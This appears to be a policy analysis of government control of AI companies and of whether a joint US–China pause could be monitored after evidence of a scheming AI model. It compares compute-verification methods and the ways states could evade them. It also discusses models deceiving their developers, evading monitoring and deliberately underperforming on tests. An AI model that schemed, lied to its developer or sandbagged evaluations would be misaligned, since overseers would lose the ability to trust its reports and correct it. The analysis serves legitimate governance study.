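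Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). It will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its stated purpose is to help the United States lead in AI, but Trump has not said what powers it will have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Bessent's membership could still be useful, because he leads AI talks with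 Beijing and could raise a scheming finding there.

US politicians have begun to consider public ownership of AI companies. The Cairo Review reports that Trump showed interest in government stakes in leading AI companies in early June, after his administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which the Cairo Review describes as early contingency planning. Anthropic's proposed bill was much weaker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill* (2026), it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evidence that a model had lied to its developer would probably not meet that standard.

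Arguments about government ownership of AI don't follow party lines. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution prompts calls for central control in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocks Republicans for supporting state stakes in private companies. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) takes the opposite side, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to oligarchs.

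The Cairo Review describes American control of AI in stages: the government sees what companies are doing, attaches conditions to releases, builds models into military and intelligence work, and finally, after a crisis, formally takes over. By December 2026 the US government had begun the third stage, but it relied on voluntary arrangements to see what companies were doing and had attached conditions to a release only once, in an improvised way. It had not come close to a formal takeover, even after the clearest evidence so far that developers can lose track of their own models.

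### Would state control make a later pause easier?

A government that controls its AI developers could stop them all with one order. It could also assure another state that the work had stopped, which a single company can't credibly do on behalf of its rivals.

But the government would have to find out that something was wrong, and secrecy rules would cut off most of the sources that exposed the incidents of 2026. An engineer with a security clearance who went to the press could go to prison, and outside reviewers such as METR might lose their access.

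Governments would also find it harder to switch off a model they depend on. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An agency that relies on a model for such work would see a pause as a loss of its own capability, and would have a strong influence on the decision. Owning a stake in the developer would also give a government a financial reason to avoid a pause. If the US government held 10% of a company worth $1 trillion, and a pause halved the share price, the Treasury would lose $50 billion on paper.

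A takeover would make Beijing more suspicious too. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will put national security ahead of a company's safety commitments. If the US government took over a developer after evidence that its model was scheming, and then announced a pause, those analysts could reasonably suspect that the work was continuing in secret.

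Much therefore depends on which kind of control governments acquire first. Reporting duties, independent testing and the power to halt a model would help a government recognise when to pause and enforce the decision. Classified research and military reliance on AI would make pausing harder. Washington can now halt releases, but it is also increasing its military reliance on AI, and its testing remains voluntary and focused on hacking. Beijing has more of the tools it would need to order a pause at home, but foreigners would find it hard to tell whether its laboratories had obeyed.

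## Could a joint pause be monitored?

If Washington and Beijing both accepted a finding of scheming and agreed to pause, each would want to know whether the other had stopped. In the worked payoff example, a state that put the risk of disaster at 10% needed to be 43% sure that its rival would slow down. Compliance monitoring, or checking that a state or company keeps to a limit it has accepted, could give a distrustful state that confidence. Monitoring is easier in one way than checking evidence about a model, because an inspector can count chips without judging whether a model is scheming. But the limit has to be one that inspectors can check and that also addresses the danger.

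### What governments could limit

| Limit | What outsiders could see | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Release of new models | Almost everything, because products appear in public | The developer's own use of the model |
| Internal use of a model | Almost nothing | Other models with the same fault |
| Training above a set amount of computing | Large data centres and their power supply, but not the work inside | Smaller or more efficient training runs |
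| AI research done by AI | Almost nothing | Research that people do themselves |

A ban on release would be the easiest to monitor but the least useful after a model was found to be scheming, because that model might never have been released. Researchers have given more thought to monitoring how models are trained than how they are used. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) focuses on detecting unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised use to later work.

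Limits on automated research would be the hardest to check. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which would be unreliable if one of them were scheming. METR had unusually good access for an outsider, but it found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its November assessment had several plausible interpretations. Its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine that evidence.

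### Where a cheat would look

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, breaks monitoring of large-scale computing into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the known data centres did any undeclared work, and whether there are hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will choose the method that monitors are least likely to catch. If monitors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of secret sites, it would build a secret site, and the system would be only about 20% effective.

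Baker and colleagues cover work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. That includes training a leading model, but a scheming model that already exists could run on far fewer chips.

The proposal combines six layers of monitoring: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. Any one layer should be enough to answer all four questions, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

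Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate how long many of the same methods would take to design and put in place. They assume political will like that of the United States after September 11, and say they have low confidence in most of the figures.

| Method | Time to build | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registering and counting chips | Under a year | What the chips are doing, and chips that nobody declared |
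| Locating chips remotely | 2 to 4 years | Chips whose identity somebody has copied |
| Satellite images | Under a year | Small or disguised sites, and the work inside any site |
| Joint control of what enters and leaves data centres | Under 2 years | Changes in software |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Under a year | Use of models that already exist |
| Secure devices attached to chips | 2 to 5 years | Chips without the device |
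| Re-running samples of declared work | 1 to 5 years | Work that nobody declared |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Under a year | Secrets kept by a few loyal people |

### Counting chips and watching buildings

Inspectors could start with a register of who owns each advanced chip and where it is, then visit data centres and check a random sample. New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to track because millions were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and no central register had tracked them. Smuggled chips would be the most likely to be missing from a Chinese register.

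Chips could also report their location. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from no more than 1,500 kilometres away. However, each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

Satellites can find big new buildings, and infrared images can show the steady heat of a data centre that runs day and night. But these images can't easily distinguish AI from other computing. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 130 megawatts, which is less than 1% of the data-centre capacity that Everlyn and colleagues count in China. The reactors on some aircraft carriers generate about as much, so a determined state could power a secret site without the public grid. Baker and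 colleagues therefore treat satellite images only as a supplement.

Inspectors inside a data centre could do more by installing cameras, controlling what enters and leaves, and limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange large amounts of data. Answering users' questions needs much less traffic, so a data centre with slow links between groups could go on serving customers but would struggle to train a large model. Scher and Thiergart think existing technology is nearly good enough for this and that inspectors would not have to read any code, although better methods of training across distant sites could get around these limits.

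The same feature makes these connection limits a poor remedy for scheming. They still allow a model to run, which is enough for it to do research for its developer or hide its actions.

### Checking the work itself

A developer could declare the data and code for each training run, along with copies of the model saved at intervals. Monitors would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run and check whether they reached the next saved copy. They would then compare the computing needed for the declared runs with what the developer's chips could have done in that time. If too little were left over for a forbidden training run, the developer would pass.

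Inspectors could not compare declared and actual computing exactly, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that a developer declares as 10^25 operations might take 1.5 × 10^25, so a dishonest developer could claim this kind of waste and use a third of the computing for something else. The two sides would also need a data centre that both trusted to re-run the calculations, since the records would contain the most valuable secrets of an AI company and perhaps of its government.

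Power meters reveal less, but they are easier to fool. Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training as ordinary use by accepting a slowdown of perhaps 20%. They suggest letting inspectors read the code once while recording the power pattern of permitted work. The inspectors would then watch only the meters, and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed.

The most ambitious method puts a small secure computer beside each AI chip, in a sealed case that disables the chip if anybody opens it. The device could record the chip's work or prevent the chip from running without a licence. Baker and colleagues doubt that security features inside today's chips would stop a government. Researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's security features in 2024, and a graduate student with a laptop broke an earlier Intel security device in 2020. Replacing 4 million chips with more secure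 ones at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices outside the chip avoid that expense, but each side would have to be sure the other had not hidden a backdoor in them.

Funding has also been short. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for such secure devices in 2024, enough to buy about 137 of those chips. Scher and Thiergart's estimates count from the start of serious work, so the devices may be little closer to ready than they were when the two wrote two years ago.

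### People who might talk

Whistleblowers could expose a secret training run without any new technology. The published credits for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, list 85 core contributors and 287 contributors in all. If each person who knew about a secret run independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 57% with 85 people and 94% with 287.

If AI did most of the work and only 10 people knew, that chance would fall to about 10%. Baker and colleagues expect automation to weaken this layer, though people will still run the companies and build the data centres. They suggest in a footnote that developers could train AI engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A rival would be very reluctant to rely on those reports after evidence that an AI model was scheming.

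A state could also punish people who talk, as Chinese police did when they reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the COVID-19 outbreak. Regular meetings between staff and foreign inspectors would make such punishment harder to hide, but the state would have to allow them. Other governments could spy without permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. But publishing intelligence can expose its source.

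### Better algorithms shrink the target

Most of these methods look for large amounts of computing, on the assumption that dangerous models need it. Evidence from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, weakens that assumption. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. A limit at 10^26, the figure in California's law, would have let most of those runs go ahead. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computing used in Anthropic's training have usually been too high, so outsiders could misjudge a rival's training runs even if they were careful.

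At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then two years later about 11,000 of these chips could train an equally capable model in the same time, using around 14 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts.

One response is a much lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen such chips would need about two years at top speed to reach the limit, so anyone cheating would have to assemble many unmonitored clusters. The draft would also restrict research that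 could make the limits obsolete. It presents its numbers as best guesses that experts are expected to revise. These rules would be intrusive, since 16 chips fit in a couple of servers and monitoring research means monitoring people and ideas.

Another response is to limit the total computing power a developer uses for research. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to try out their ideas. Such a limit would restrain automated research as well as training, but monitors would have to distinguish experiments from ordinary use of the same chips.

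Baker and colleagues do not expect any fixed limit to hold indefinitely. They see monitoring as a way to watch the newest abilities while people prepare defences. For scheming, that would mean working out, before stronger models become easy to build, why a model deceived its developer.

### The companies' own limits

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that companies pause together. If a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop certain work and tell the others, who would stop related work until they had adequate precautions. They warned that such an agreement among competitors might break antitrust law. No such scheme came into force, and the slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 were separate decisions.

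The idea returned in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) reports that he suggested perplexity as the shared measure. He had already written that no laboratory could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI backed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each increase, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

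Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. Developers measure perplexity after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve, but raised three objections. The first is that perplexity doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pre-training result but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower, 137 to 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the less capable model first.

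Developers could also raise a model's measured perplexity without making the model weaker. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model that never used the letter "Z" would predict ordinary English badly but could surely still be very capable. They still support a perplexity limit as part of a larger scheme, because a number is harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety argument. Pachocki himself had listed difficulties, including that laboratories' results are hard to compare.

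Kaplan's remaining objection, the most relevant to scheming, is that companies unable to improve pre-training would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries more risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore encourage the training most likely to produce a schemer.

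He would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up research. These measures relate more directly to the danger, but a model that deliberately did badly on the tests would look safe on all of them. They also require access to the company, which Dario Amodei wants the law to provide. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses principles that include giving evaluators the same access as employees and setting a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

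These plans are mainly for companies, and a foreign government would need its own assurance. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki want an international body that could slow frontier development if needed. The body would have to decide whose text to use for measuring perplexity and who may run the test, and Chinese developers would have to accept its decisions.

### What could start within weeks

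Governments could stop releases almost at once, as Washington did with Fable 5. A developer could switch off a named model, and staff or resident evaluators could confirm that it was off. Anthropic already plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access like that of its own risk teams. Shutting down whole data centres would be easier to check from outside, because chips can't run without power, but it would cut off hospitals, businesses and other users.

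Chip counts, visits and limits on connections could plausibly begin within months if both governments pushed hard. Reliable checks of declared work and secure devices on the chips would probably take years, so governments that waited for them would have no pause when they most needed one.

They could instead begin with a short pause, which would limit how much either side could gain by cheating. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the American leader. If both sides agreed to stop for 60 days and China secretly carried on at its usual pace, it would still be about a month behind. If the United States cheated, its lead would grow to about five months. China would therefore have more to lose from an unmonitored short pause, although American companies leak more to the press, which gives China some monitoring.

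A longer pause would need inspectors, which raises Vaynman and Volpe's objection about military secrets. The same American models serve companies and spy agencies, so a Chinese inspector who asked what a data centre was doing might be asking about intelligence work against China.
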